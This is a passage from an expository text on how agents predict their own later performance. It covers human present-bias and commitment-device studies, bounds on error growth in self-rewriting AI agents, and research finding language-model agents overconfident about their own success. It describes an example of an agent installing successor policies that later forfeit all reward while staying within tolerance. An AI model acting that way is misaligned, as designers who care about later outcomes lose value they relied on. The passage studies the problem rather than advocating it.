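The proof is short. If the agent is going to lose δ from step t onward, that loss counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. The first choice may cost no more than ε altogether, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is a cap, because the agent can't lose more than the whole value of the future, and that is at most 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

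| Step | Largest later loss if γ = 0.9 | Largest later loss if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.013 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.019 |
| 500 | 10 (everything) | 1.5 |
| 918 | 10 (everything) | 100 (everything) |

An agent can come close to these limits. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, another gives nothing, and γ is 0.9. The first policy takes the good action and installs a second policy, which does the same and installs a third. This continues for 66 steps, after which every policy takes the other action. From step 67 onward, the agent loses all of the 10 it could still have had. Discounted to the start, however, this loss is only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the allowance of 0.01.

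By the agent's own standard, almost nothing has gone wrong, but the loss matters to someone who cares more about step 67 than the agent did at step 1. Tětek and colleagues think designers often will care more, because they may have introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

The limit is on the average loss, so a large loss can also come much earlier if it follows a rare event. With γ = 0.9, the agent could install a policy that does nothing useful after a first observation that has probability 0.001. It would lose 9 whenever that observation occurred, but this would lower the value of its first choice by only 0.009.

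If an agent can't rewrite itself and its choice in every situation is within ε of the best, its expected loss from any step onward is at most ε. The agent that rewrites itself has to meet this standard only once, so a designer could keep its loss from growing by holding each new policy to the original standard before it takes over. That would require a test accurate to within ε. Tětek and his co-authors warn that an agent might not gain much from knowing it is imperfect, because its reasoning about its imperfection would be imperfect too.

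### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

Errors in an agent's goals or beliefs don't grow in this way as long as it still optimizes perfectly. Suppose its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. The agent will choose the best policies according to this function and reject any change that would make its successors worse by the same function, so the error stays the same size from one version to the next.

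The loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of ε at each step can raise or lower the agent's estimate of a plan's value by ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 appears because the agent may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the one it rejects. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.2 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 2 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. For example, if the better action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0.98 and the agent estimates both at 0.99, it might take the worse one every time.

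Wrong beliefs can do more damage, even though they don't get worse. Suppose that at each step, the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε. Over t steps, its probability for a whole sequence of observations can be wrong by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.01, that is about 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. Tětek and his co-authors show that the loss is at most

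2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1.7 out of 10 when γ is 0.9, but 99.5 out of 100 when γ is 0.99. So it rules out very little for an agent that looks far ahead.

They illustrate such a loss with a task that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first bad observation and nothing afterward. One action is safe and the other has a 2% chance of a bad observation, but the agent thinks both have a 1% chance. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about two-thirds of the available value at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 postpones the worst loss due to rewriting from step 67 to step 918, but it also makes the agent much more vulnerable to errors in its beliefs about the world.

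All of these are worst cases. Tětek and his co-authors assume a strict limit on the size of each error, unlimited freedom to rewrite, and no people who can correct the system. They claim only that these assumptions allow an agent to do this badly, not that a typical agent would. To estimate what is likely, a designer would need a model of how often errors of each size occur, which they leave for later work.

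### How reliable each step has to be

A tolerance is easier to work out for an agent that has a fixed number of steps and cannot rewrite itself. Suppose each action it takes is worth at most ε less than the best one, assuming perfect choices afterwards. A possibilist planner would measure a mistake this way, which leaves out any later mistakes. With those included and a discount factor of γ, the total loss is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is no more than ε/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the loss over T steps is at most Tε.

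In the example of a task worth 10, where declining is worth 6 and failing is worth 0, declining becomes the better choice only if later errors lower the expected value of attempting the task by more than 4. If the task has ten steps that must all succeed, that allows an expected loss of 0.4 per step. A failed step loses at most 10, so a failure rate of 4% per step is low enough, whether or not the failures are independent.

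If the failures are independent, a slightly lower success rate per step is enough. Ten steps that each succeed with probability r all succeed with probability r¹⁰. This must exceed 0.6, the one-step threshold for follow-through on this task, so r must be above the tenth root of 0.6, which is about 95%. At 90% per step, the agent finishes only 35% of the time and should decline.

Retries make a large difference. If the agent notices every failed step and can try it once more, a step fails only if both attempts do. Its chance of success is 1 − (1 − r)², and r has to be only about 78%. The table gives the reliability required of a single attempt, both for this task and for the version where a client relies on the work and the threshold is 0.8:

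| Steps | Threshold 0.6, no retry | Threshold 0.6, one retry | Threshold 0.8, no retry | Threshold 0.8, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 37% | 80% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 78% | 97.8% | 85% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 93% | 99.8% | 95% |

The figures for retries hold only if trying again takes no extra time or resources, the first failure did no lasting harm, the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and the agent notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the success rate required at each step, for ten steps and a threshold of 0.6, rises from 78% to 91%. Retries work best for slips, since someone who skips a step because she no longer wants to finish will probably skip it again.

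One unreliable step may be tolerable if the others are reliable. If nine of the ten steps succeed 99% of the time, the tenth needs to succeed only 66% of the time. But an early step can also make later ones less reliable, as the whisky did to the program looking for gold. If every step succeeds 97% of the time, the agent finishes 74% of the time and should accept. If the first step lowers the reliability of the other nine to 93%, it finishes only about 50% of the time and should decline.

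The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the agent can do the first five steps before it promises anything, and can still decline and receive the full 6 if one fails. A failure in those steps then leaves it no worse off than declining at the start. Only the last five steps have to meet the threshold together, so each needs a reliability of about 90.3% instead of 95%. A designer can therefore make a plan safer by putting the steps most likely to fail before the point where failure becomes worse than declining at the start.

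If a task never ends and one failure ruins it, no fixed reliability per step below 100% is enough. The chance of getting through n steps without a failure shrinks towards 0 as n grows, which is why a one-in-ten-million chance of a slip was enough to defeat Eve. The agent can meet the threshold only if its failures become rarer over time. For example, if the first step fails 20% of the time and each later step fails half as often as the one before, the chances of failure add up to 40%, so the agent has at least a 60% chance of never failing.

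## How well people and language-model agents predict their own later performance

A reliability threshold is useful only to an agent that knows roughly how reliable it is. To test whether people know this about themselves, researchers ask them what they will do later, or infer their expectations from what they pay for, and then compare those expectations with what they do. Researchers have tested language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task step by step, in much the same way.

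### Choosing work for today and for later

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin paid 100 people to do dull transcription work over seven weeks. Participants chose how many tasks to do at various wages, either that day or on a later date. They also predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, from which Augenblick and Rabin estimated a β of 0.83.

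Participants' predictions show how much of this bias they knew about. Suppose a participant would choose 50 tasks for next Tuesday if she decided today, but only 45 if she decided on Tuesday. If she were asked today to predict Tuesday's choice, she would say 45 if she were sophisticated and 50 if she were naive. Participants' actual predictions were much closer to the naive answer. In the version of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* on Rabin's website, individual estimates imply that participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias. On average, then, they behaved as if β were 0.83 but expected it to be about 0.97 or 0.98.

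A β of 0.83 corresponds to a multiplier b of 1.2, which is large enough to make a naive agent keep putting off sending Akerlof's box, since the threshold is about 1.11. Forgetting can't explain the result, because participants made each choice on the spot. Uncertainty about how they would feel on the day isn't enough to explain it either, because it should have made some predictions too low and others too high. But participants may have misjudged more than their self-control. Augenblick and Rabin also found signs of projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones.

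### Paying for visits that never happen

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier inferred people's expectations from the contracts they bought. They used about three years of billing and attendance records for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, customers could pay $70 to $85 a month until they cancelled, buy a year's membership for the price of ten months, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

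The 866 monthly members without a subsidy paid an average of $75.26 a month in their first six months and went 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 per visit. The monthly fee is cheaper than the pass only for someone who goes more than about 7.5 times a month. Eighty percent of these members would have saved money by using the pass for the same number of visits. Monthly members who joined early enough for DellaVigna and Malmendier to follow them for several years spent an average of $1,423, which was $614 more than the same visits would have cost with the pass.

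DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a shopping mall. Those who used a health club predicted an average of 9.5 visits in the coming month, while members in the club records averaged 4.17. At 9.5 visits, the monthly fee would come to about $8 a visit, less than the $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass. When asked to assume they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass to a $70 monthly fee. Most people therefore chose the cheaper option when they had a realistic forecast. The other 18 would have paid $70 for visits that cost $50 with the pass, so some people may like monthly fees for reasons other than overestimating how often they will go.

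One such reason is self-control. A customer who knows her self-control is weak might choose a monthly fee because once she has paid it, each visit is free and she is more likely to go. This could explain why members paid $17 per visit even if they forecast their attendance correctly. It is a weaker explanation for how slowly they cancelled. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of her contract, at a cost of $187, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. One in five waited at least four months.

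DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long different agents would take to cancel if cancelling saved them $1 a day but took effort they would pay about $15 to avoid. A sophisticated agent would take less than 15 days on average, even with a β of 0.5. A naive agent with a β of 0.7 would take over 60 days on average, with about a 20% chance of taking more than 120. This matches the records, but only if the effort of cancelling is nearly the same every day. If it varied a lot, the naive agent would soon reach a day when cancelling was easy enough to do at once.

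Forgetting could also explain late cancellations, but not why members overpaid from the start. A customer who knew she was forgetful would have had a reason to prefer the annual contract, which ended automatically, yet about nine in ten chose the monthly contract. Monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months, although they had paid extra for the right to leave at any time.

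Another possibility is that sales staff pressed people into monthly contracts. DellaVigna and Malmendier checked part of this explanation with members of a health insurance plan that listed both a discounted monthly fee and a $6 price per visit. Those who chose the monthly fee still paid $10.31 per visit, so ignorance of the cheaper option doesn't explain their choice, though pressure from staff still might. People may also have overestimated how efficiently they would deal with chores in general, which leads to the same behaviour without present bias.

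Selection is harder to rule out, because the clubs recorded no visits by people who paid each time. Suppose everyone would go six times a month, but half expect to go four times and half expect to go eight. Their forecasts are right on average. With a monthly fee of $75, only those who expect eight visits choose the monthly contract, and they pay $12.50 per visit. The records would then make customers look overconfident because they included only those who had guessed too high. The mall survey is less vulnerable to this problem, since the interviewers didn't choose people by contract, but it compares one group's forecasts with another group's visits.

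### Rebates and forms

Experiments on redeeming payments avoid both problems by collecting a forecast from every participant and then observing the same people. In a 2011 experiment by Keith Ericson, students chose between a guaranteed payment and a larger one they would get only if they remembered to send an email five months later. A student who prefers the conditional payment of $20 to a guaranteed $15 must think she has at least a 75% chance of sending the email, unless she enjoys risk. *Buy Baits and Consumer Sophistication* (Rodemeier, 2020) reports that the students' choices implied an average chance of at least 76%, but that only 53% of them sent the email.

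In *Everyone believes in redemption*, Tasoff and Letzler (2014) found a larger gap, of 49 percentage points, between expected and actual redemption when participants had to post a form to claim their money. According to Rodemeier, participants' choices implied that they thought they had at least a 79% chance of posting the form, but 30% posted it.

Tasoff and Letzler also tried three remedies. Telling people how few of an earlier group had redeemed the form reduced the gap by 7 points, and reminding them of the deadline reduced it by 8. These effects may not be real, because in another version of the abstract they report that neither remedy had any effect. Making the form easier to redeem worked much better, increasing redemption and halving the gap.

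At a conference, Letzler and Tasoff (2012) reported that the people most confident of redeeming the form were also the most overoptimistic. Part of this would happen with any noisy forecast, since the highest guesses tend to be too high. But it means that an offer that depends on later effort will attract the people who misjudge themselves most, as in the monthly fee example.

Forgetting to post a form and not bothering to post it both count as a failure to redeem, so these experiments can't show which one people failed to foresee. Rodemeier separated the two in a field experiment with over 600,000 customers of a large European furniture retailer. One group saw an ordinary rebate, which they could claim by finding a code and entering it at the checkout. A second group saw the same rebate with a promise of a reminder, and a third saw a discount that applied automatically.

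The promise of a reminder attracted more buyers, which would not have happened if customers had expected to remember the code every time. From the size of the increase, Rodemeier estimated that customers thought they had a 73% chance of remembering. The actual figure was 78%, so their predictions were accurate but slightly pessimistic.

The automatic discount attracted no more buyers than the rebate with a reminder, so customers didn't expect the code to be a nuisance. Yet 20% of buyers who received a reminder never claimed the rebate. Rodemeier estimated that entering the code bothered customers as much as losing about €20, and that they hadn't foreseen this at all. Had they foreseen it, the rebate would have increased demand by only 30% as much as it did. The retailer benefited from the mistake, because a typical rebate was 150% more profitable than an automatic discount of the same value.

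In the earlier formula p = m × c × e, the furniture shoppers estimated m, their chance of remembering, well. But they treated c × e as 1, when it was about 0.8, so they expected to redeem about 73% of the time and actually redeemed about 62%. Ericson's students seem to have been too optimistic about m as well. But they had to remember an unfamiliar task for five months, while the shoppers only had to remember a common type of rebate until checkout.

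### Why behaviour alone may not reveal a naive agent

Rodemeier's customers may have misjudged their own willingness to make an effort, or they may have thought the code would be easier to use than it was. Only the first mistake would make them naive about themselves, but either would lead them to buy the same furniture and leave the same rebates unclaimed.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares such explanations. It starts with a large set of possible agents, which differ in their tastes, beliefs, tendency to make mistakes and strength of present bias. Each is naive, sophisticated or free of present bias. For each agent, the program calculates how likely that agent would be to behave as observed, then multiplies the result by the agent's prior probability.

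Several of these agents would take the same path as Alice, who set out towards the vegetarian café and stopped for doughnuts. She may be naive, or she may have wanted doughnuts all along and skipped a shop nearer to where she started because she didn't know it was open or liked its doughnuts less. Beth's detour to the café looks like a sophisticated way to avoid temptation, but if a noodle shop along her route was closed, she may have tried it first and then settled for the café.

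Evans and his co-authors asked 31 people to explain Alice's path and 40 to explain Beth's, without telling them what either agent liked or knew. Both the people and the program favoured explanations based on mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences over those based on present bias. The naive explanation requires something of a coincidence, because Alice must like the café enough to set out for it but only slightly more than the doughnuts, since she stopped at the shop.

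People's answers changed when they had more information. Another 120 people were told that the agent knew which places were open and saw two earlier trips suggesting it preferred the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. In a third test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people thought it did. An analysis without present bias would have inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a mistake.

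The 59% also depends on the program's starting assumptions. A lower assumed rate of slips raises the figure. Agreement between the program and a group of people doesn't show that either is right, since nobody knows what an imaginary diner wants.

People's forecasts of their own behaviour can help distinguish the naive from the sophisticated when their choices don't. Suppose gym customers are equally likely to be naive or sophisticated, and 60% of each group would choose the monthly fee. If a customer chooses it, the odds that she is naive stay at 50:50. Now suppose 80% of the naive buyers would predict at least nine visits a month, but only 10% of the sophisticated ones would. If she predicts at least nine visits, the probability that she is naive rises to 8/9, or about 89%.

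### Whether language models know what they can do

Researchers can get forecasts from language models more easily than from shoppers, and can repeat the test hundreds of times. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began with 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model for its chance of solving a task in one attempt, and separately had it try. They turned off the hidden reasoning that some models do before they answer, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chance of success.

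They measured two kinds of accuracy. A model is overconfident if its average estimate of its chance of success is higher than the share of tasks it solves. Discrimination is how well its estimates separate the tasks it solves from those it fails, measured by the chance that a task it solves gets a higher estimate than one it fails. A model that solves 60% of the tasks and estimates 60% for each is not overconfident, but its estimates don't help in choosing between tasks.

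Barkan and his co-authors found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the researchers found no such trend among Llama or GPT models.

This differs from a present-biased person's mistake, because someone who doesn't post a form could have posted it, while a model that fails a programming task may be unable to do it. But both need to know their chance of success before they accept a task.

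In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for accepting a job and succeeding, lost $1 for accepting and failing, and got nothing for declining. By the formula for p*, it should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The experimenters drew the jobs from tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, and chose them so that half were within each model's ability. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. The experimenters told the model the result after each job, and warned it in the instructions that accepting and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

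Over 512 such sequences, some models learned much more than others. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers by the fifth job, and its profit rose because it took only the jobs that looked most promising. It had not become any better at telling easy jobs from hard ones, and its estimates fell only somewhat. Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures.

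The models' decisions mostly made sense given their estimates. Each model accepted jobs above a fairly consistent level of confidence and declined those below it, with some aversion to risk. As with the people in the mall, their forecasts were a bigger problem than their decisions. If an agent succeeds at only 60% of the tasks it rates at 90%, an operator can partly correct for this by instructing it to accept only tasks it rates above 90%. That doesn't help if the agent gives every task the same rating.

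The third experiment tested whether forecasts improve during a long task. Ten models tried to fix bugs in real software on 499 tasks from a collection called SWE-bench Verified. On each task, a model could use tools, such as a command line, up to 70 times. After each use, Barkan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to succeed. They expected the estimates to become more accurate as the model learned about the problem.

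Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. At first they got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. But their confidence also kept rising gradually on the tasks they would fail, and late in the work they distinguished the two less well than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

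These results could overstate the problem in two ways. If the tests used to mark solutions reject some correct ones, an accurate estimate will look overconfident. A model may also act on a different estimate from the one it states, although the two agreed closely in the job experiment. Barkan and his co-authors had no human results on the same tasks, but they cite a study of trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models usually predicted their own accuracy at least as well as people predicted theirs. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may forecast better, but in these experiments more capable models did not reliably do so.

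### How errors build up over a long task

An agent that estimates its chance of finishing a long task also has to allow for many small chances of error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the simplest case, where every step succeeds with the same probability r and one error ruins the task. The longest task the agent completes with probability s then has about

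ln(s)/ln(r)

steps. At r = 99%, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this rises to about 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

To see whether real models follow this pattern, Sinha and his co-authors designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the experimenters give it a word from the list, and it looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But when it could not reason before answering, even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

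The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. A longer record of past turns might be harder to process, or a model's own mistakes might lead to more mistakes. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on the 100th turn. The largest models were still almost perfect when the record had no errors, but they did worse the more errors it contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text with the most likely next words will continue a text full of errors with another error.

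Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it affects the chance of success only when the agent can recover from errors. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, as in the earlier figures for retries, an agent facing ten steps at 78% each has about a 61% chance of finishing. If the second attempt succeeds only 60% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.6 = 0.912, and the agent finishes only about 40% of the time. With a threshold of 0.6, it should then decline a task that it would otherwise have been right to accept.

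Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer avoided the effect. They were just as accurate on the 100th turn when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting old turns from the record helped models without this training, but telling a model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and his co-authors searched for the largest number of words that a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Their formula gives the success rate per step that each result would imply if errors were independent and equally likely throughout:

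| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The four models differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point in per-step accuracy, but one can handle 18 times as many steps as another. Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, so a model that does it well may not be reliable at other tasks. But Sinha and his co-authors also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop.

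### What task lengths show about reliability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures reliability on longer and more varied work. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a given probability. Its May 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The first figure is only a lower limit because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

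If the model had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its success rate would halve every 16 hours and would fall to 80% at 16 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 5.2 hours. The measured figure is about two hours shorter, so the model fails more often on fairly short tasks than its performance on long ones would suggest if its failure rate were constant.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same figures even if the model doesn't become more careful as it works. For example, suppose the model never failed at 45% of tasks and had about a 13% chance of failing in each hour of the others. It would complete about 80% of three-hour tasks and about 50% of 16-hour tasks, and most of its successes at 16 hours would be on the easy tasks.

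An operator can use such figures to limit the length of tasks an agent accepts. In the standard example, where accepting requires a follow-through probability above 0.6, three-hour tasks are worth accepting, but 16-hour tasks are not if their success rate is close to 50%. If a client relies on the work and the threshold is 0.8, even three-hour tasks are borderline. But the operator's own tasks may be harder or easier than METR's, and an average over many tasks cannot be used to predict which ones will fail.

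METR's figures also don't measure whether a model can predict its own failures. Suppose three agents have the same 16-hour time horizon, meaning each would complete half of a set of 16-hour tasks if it attempted them all. A success is worth 10, a failure 0 and declining 6. The first agent can't tell which tasks it can do. It would average 5 by accepting them all, so it should decline them all and get 6. The second can tell perfectly, so it accepts the half it can do, declines the rest and averages 8. The third accepts 80% of the tasks it can do and 20% of those it can't, and averages 7.

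## Field trials of commitment devices

People who overestimate how much they will do later may still suspect that they need a deadline or a penalty to do it. Researchers have offered commitment devices for studying, saving, exercise and medical care, and recorded how many people accepted them and how many followed through.

### Penalties that are too small

In the earlier example of present bias, with an effort of 40, a later reward of 50 and a β of 0.7, working feels worse than doing nothing by 5 when the time comes. An immediate penalty of 5 for not working would therefore be just enough to make the agent work. But the agent has to choose the penalty beforehand, and it picks the smallest one it expects to need:

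| β the agent expects to have | Penalty it chooses | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | None | Doesn't work | 0 |
| 0.79 | 0.5 | Doesn't work, and pays | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | Doesn't work, and pays | −2.5 |
| 0.71 | 4.5 | Doesn't work, and pays | −4.5 |
| 0.7 (sophisticated) | 5 | Works | 10 |

A partially naive agent chooses a penalty that is too weak and then has to pay it. The closer its estimate of its bias is to the truth, the more it loses, unless the estimate is exactly right. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) proves a general version of this result, in which any underestimate of the bias leads to too small a penalty.

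The agent doesn't choose a penalty much larger than it needs, because bad luck might force it to pay. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being too ill to work. With a penalty of 5, accepting the task is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, still more than the 6 it would get by declining. If the chance of illness is above about 27%, it should decline. With a β of 0.5, it would need a penalty of 15 and should decline if the chance of illness is above 16%. So an agent that knows it has a strong bias may refuse a commitment device, while an equally biased agent that expects to need only a small penalty accepts it.

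Uncertainty also lowers demand for commitment because it makes flexibility valuable. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, considers a task that takes about an hour and costs $5 for each day it remains undone. In his main example, β is 0.7 and the effort required varies daily between the equivalent of $0 and $40. An agent that commits to doing the task tomorrow expects an effort of $20. An agent that stays flexible waits for a day when the effort is below about $14.70, and its combined effort and delay costs average about $16. Without present bias, the average would be $15. Procrastination therefore costs the present-biased agent only about a dollar, and it is better off without a fixed date. If the effort were $20 every day, the agent would gain nothing by waiting and would be willing to commit.

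Laibson finds that a $5 charge for setting up the commitment removes most of the remaining demand. Partial naivety reduces demand further, because agents who underestimate their bias don't expect to lose much by procrastinating. He points out that the market offers very few such devices except those that behavioural economists or their students helped create.

### Self-imposed deadlines

Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002) reports the best-known trials of self-imposed deadlines. In one study, students could set binding deadlines for their own essays and lost 1% of the grade for each day late. Students could always hand in essays early, so an early deadline was useful only to those who doubted they would. According to John's review of the literature, 68% of the students committed themselves in this way. In another study, people did paid proofreading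 and lost $1 for each day late. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate and will accept deadlines with penalties, but that the deadlines they choose improve their work less than some deadlines set by others.

The claim about imposed deadlines now looks doubtful. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the proofreading study with adults enrolled at a large public university in the United States. Changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. Evenly spaced deadlines imposed by the experimenters, which had produced the best performance in the original study, had no clear advantage this time. The replication did not include the essay study, so its result doesn't count against the finding that many students will set deadlines for themselves.

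Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, also found that many students wanted deadlines, but deadlines did not make them more likely to finish. John's review gives figures from an earlier version of their paper. When students had one task, 31% set themselves a deadline. Of all the students allowed to set one, 57% finished on time, compared with 46% of a control group. When they had three tasks, 48% set a deadline for the first, but only 37% of the tasks were finished on time, compared with 47% in the control group. A student who missed her own deadline could not hand the work in late, so she lost a payment of $15 to $20 that she might otherwise have earned.

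Students with a present bias put off a single task but controlled themselves when the tasks were repeated. This fits Ainslie's account, in which willpower depends on facing a series of similar choices.

### Locked savings, smoking and typing

John's review also covers three well-known trials that had better results. In the Philippines, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Twenty-eight percent of the clients opened one, and savings rose by 81% on average. But the account didn't require further deposits, and half of those who opened one paid in nothing after the opening deposit. Of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

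Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), also in the Philippines, offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up, and 66% of those failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos. The offer still raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points. If it affected only those who signed up, about 27 of every 100 of them quit because of it, with less than 700 pesos in lost savings for each extra person who quit. A contract that most people fail can therefore do good on average, though the people who lose money are not the ones who benefit.

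Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) offered data-entry workers a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed a target they had chosen. Take-up was 36%, and those who signed met the target 97.4% of the time. John points out that the penalty was large and the targets were conservative. Because the experimenters fixed the penalty, workers could not choose one that was too weak. But the high success rate is not evidence that the contract made them type much more, since they might have met a modest target anyway.

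### Savers who defaulted

John's own trial took place in low-income areas near two branches of a rural bank in the southern Philippines. Marketers visited people at home, helped them make a savings plan for a coming expense such as school fees, and gave them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. They then offered half of the participants, chosen at random, an account that made the plan binding. Clients who fell three instalments behind had to pay a penalty to charity. Clients could choose any penalty above a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, depending on their savings goal. A typical penalty was about a day's wage.

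Of the 423 people who received this offer, 114 (27%) opened the account. By the date of the planned expense, the offer had raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos, while the control group had saved an average of 27 pesos. But 63 of the 114 clients (55%) defaulted and paid the penalty.

John argues that bad luck is unlikely to explain most of the defaults. If emergencies had caused them, the defaults should have been spread over the whole savings period. Instead, 35 of the 63 clients paid in nothing after the opening deposit, and only ten defaulted after more than five instalments. Clients also reported too few emergencies to account for so many defaults. Eighty percent had chosen the smallest penalty allowed, as one would expect if they underestimated the penalty needed to make them save.

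John also tested whether people who understood their bias behaved differently. Among those whose answers to questions about money showed a present bias, the ones who reported more temptation were less likely to open the account. If they did open it, they tended to choose a larger penalty. Both results fit the model, but John measured temptation by asking people how they would use imaginary restaurant vouchers, and the penalty result is based on only 109 clients.

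Another quarter of the participants were offered a locked account like the one in the trial by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin. More of them accepted (42%), but the offer raised savings by only 148 pesos, about the same per month as in the original trial. Seventy-nine percent of these clients never made a second deposit. The offer made people more likely to buy what they had planned to save for, but also about 12 percentage points more likely to borrow to buy it. The instalment account attracted fewer people and raised savings almost three times as much, probably because it penalised clients for not paying in.

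### Patients who paid and stayed away

In rural Punjab, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-control and demand for preventive health*, tried to get people with high blood pressure, or at high risk of it, to see a doctor three times in six months. Each visit normally cost 30 rupees. Under a fixed contract, patients paid 135 rupees in advance, which covered all three visits and a deposit of 45. They got 15 rupees back at each visit. Under a second kind of contract, they paid for the visits in advance and chose the size of the deposit, which could be zero. The researchers also offered half-price visits to some patients in every group, partly to attract naive people who saw no need for commitment but would like a discount:

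| Offer | Accepted the contract | Made at least one visit |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | n/a | 8.9% |
| Fixed contract | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Contract with a chosen deposit | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Half price, no contract | n/a | 14.5% |
| Half price and a contract | 25.7% (fixed), 38.7% (chosen deposit) | 13.7% (both groups together) |

The discount was a good way to get people to sign, but those who received it with a contract were no more likely to see the doctor than those who received it alone. Depending on the contract, 62% to 77% of the people who signed never saw the doctor. The trial found no significant effect on blood pressure either. Staff visited half of the participants two weeks before the end to remind them, but this made no difference, so forgetting probably wasn't the main problem.

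Over 80% of the people who accepted the undiscounted contract that let them choose a deposit chose zero. They had still paid the fees in advance but would get nothing back for going. Bai and colleagues estimate that participants had an average β of 0.365 but expected it to be 0.795. In the earlier example, an agent with those values would think a penalty of 0.25 was enough but would need one of 21.75.

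Bai and colleagues compared the money people lost on missed visits with the number of visits they made, to judge whether the contracts did more harm than good. Under the fixed contract, each visit would have to be worth at least 115 rupees for the group as a whole to benefit. That is possible, since participants typically spent 150 rupees on a visit to get treatment. But nearly as many people made visits without a contract, so most of these visits would probably have happened anyway. The people who signed got very little for the money they lost.

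### Whether signing shows self-knowledge

Economists have often treated demand for commitment as evidence that people know about their self-control problems, since someone without them has no reason to restrict their own choices. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the midwestern United States. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment can be worth more than the certain one only as a way to make oneself go. Yet 49% chose it, as did 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

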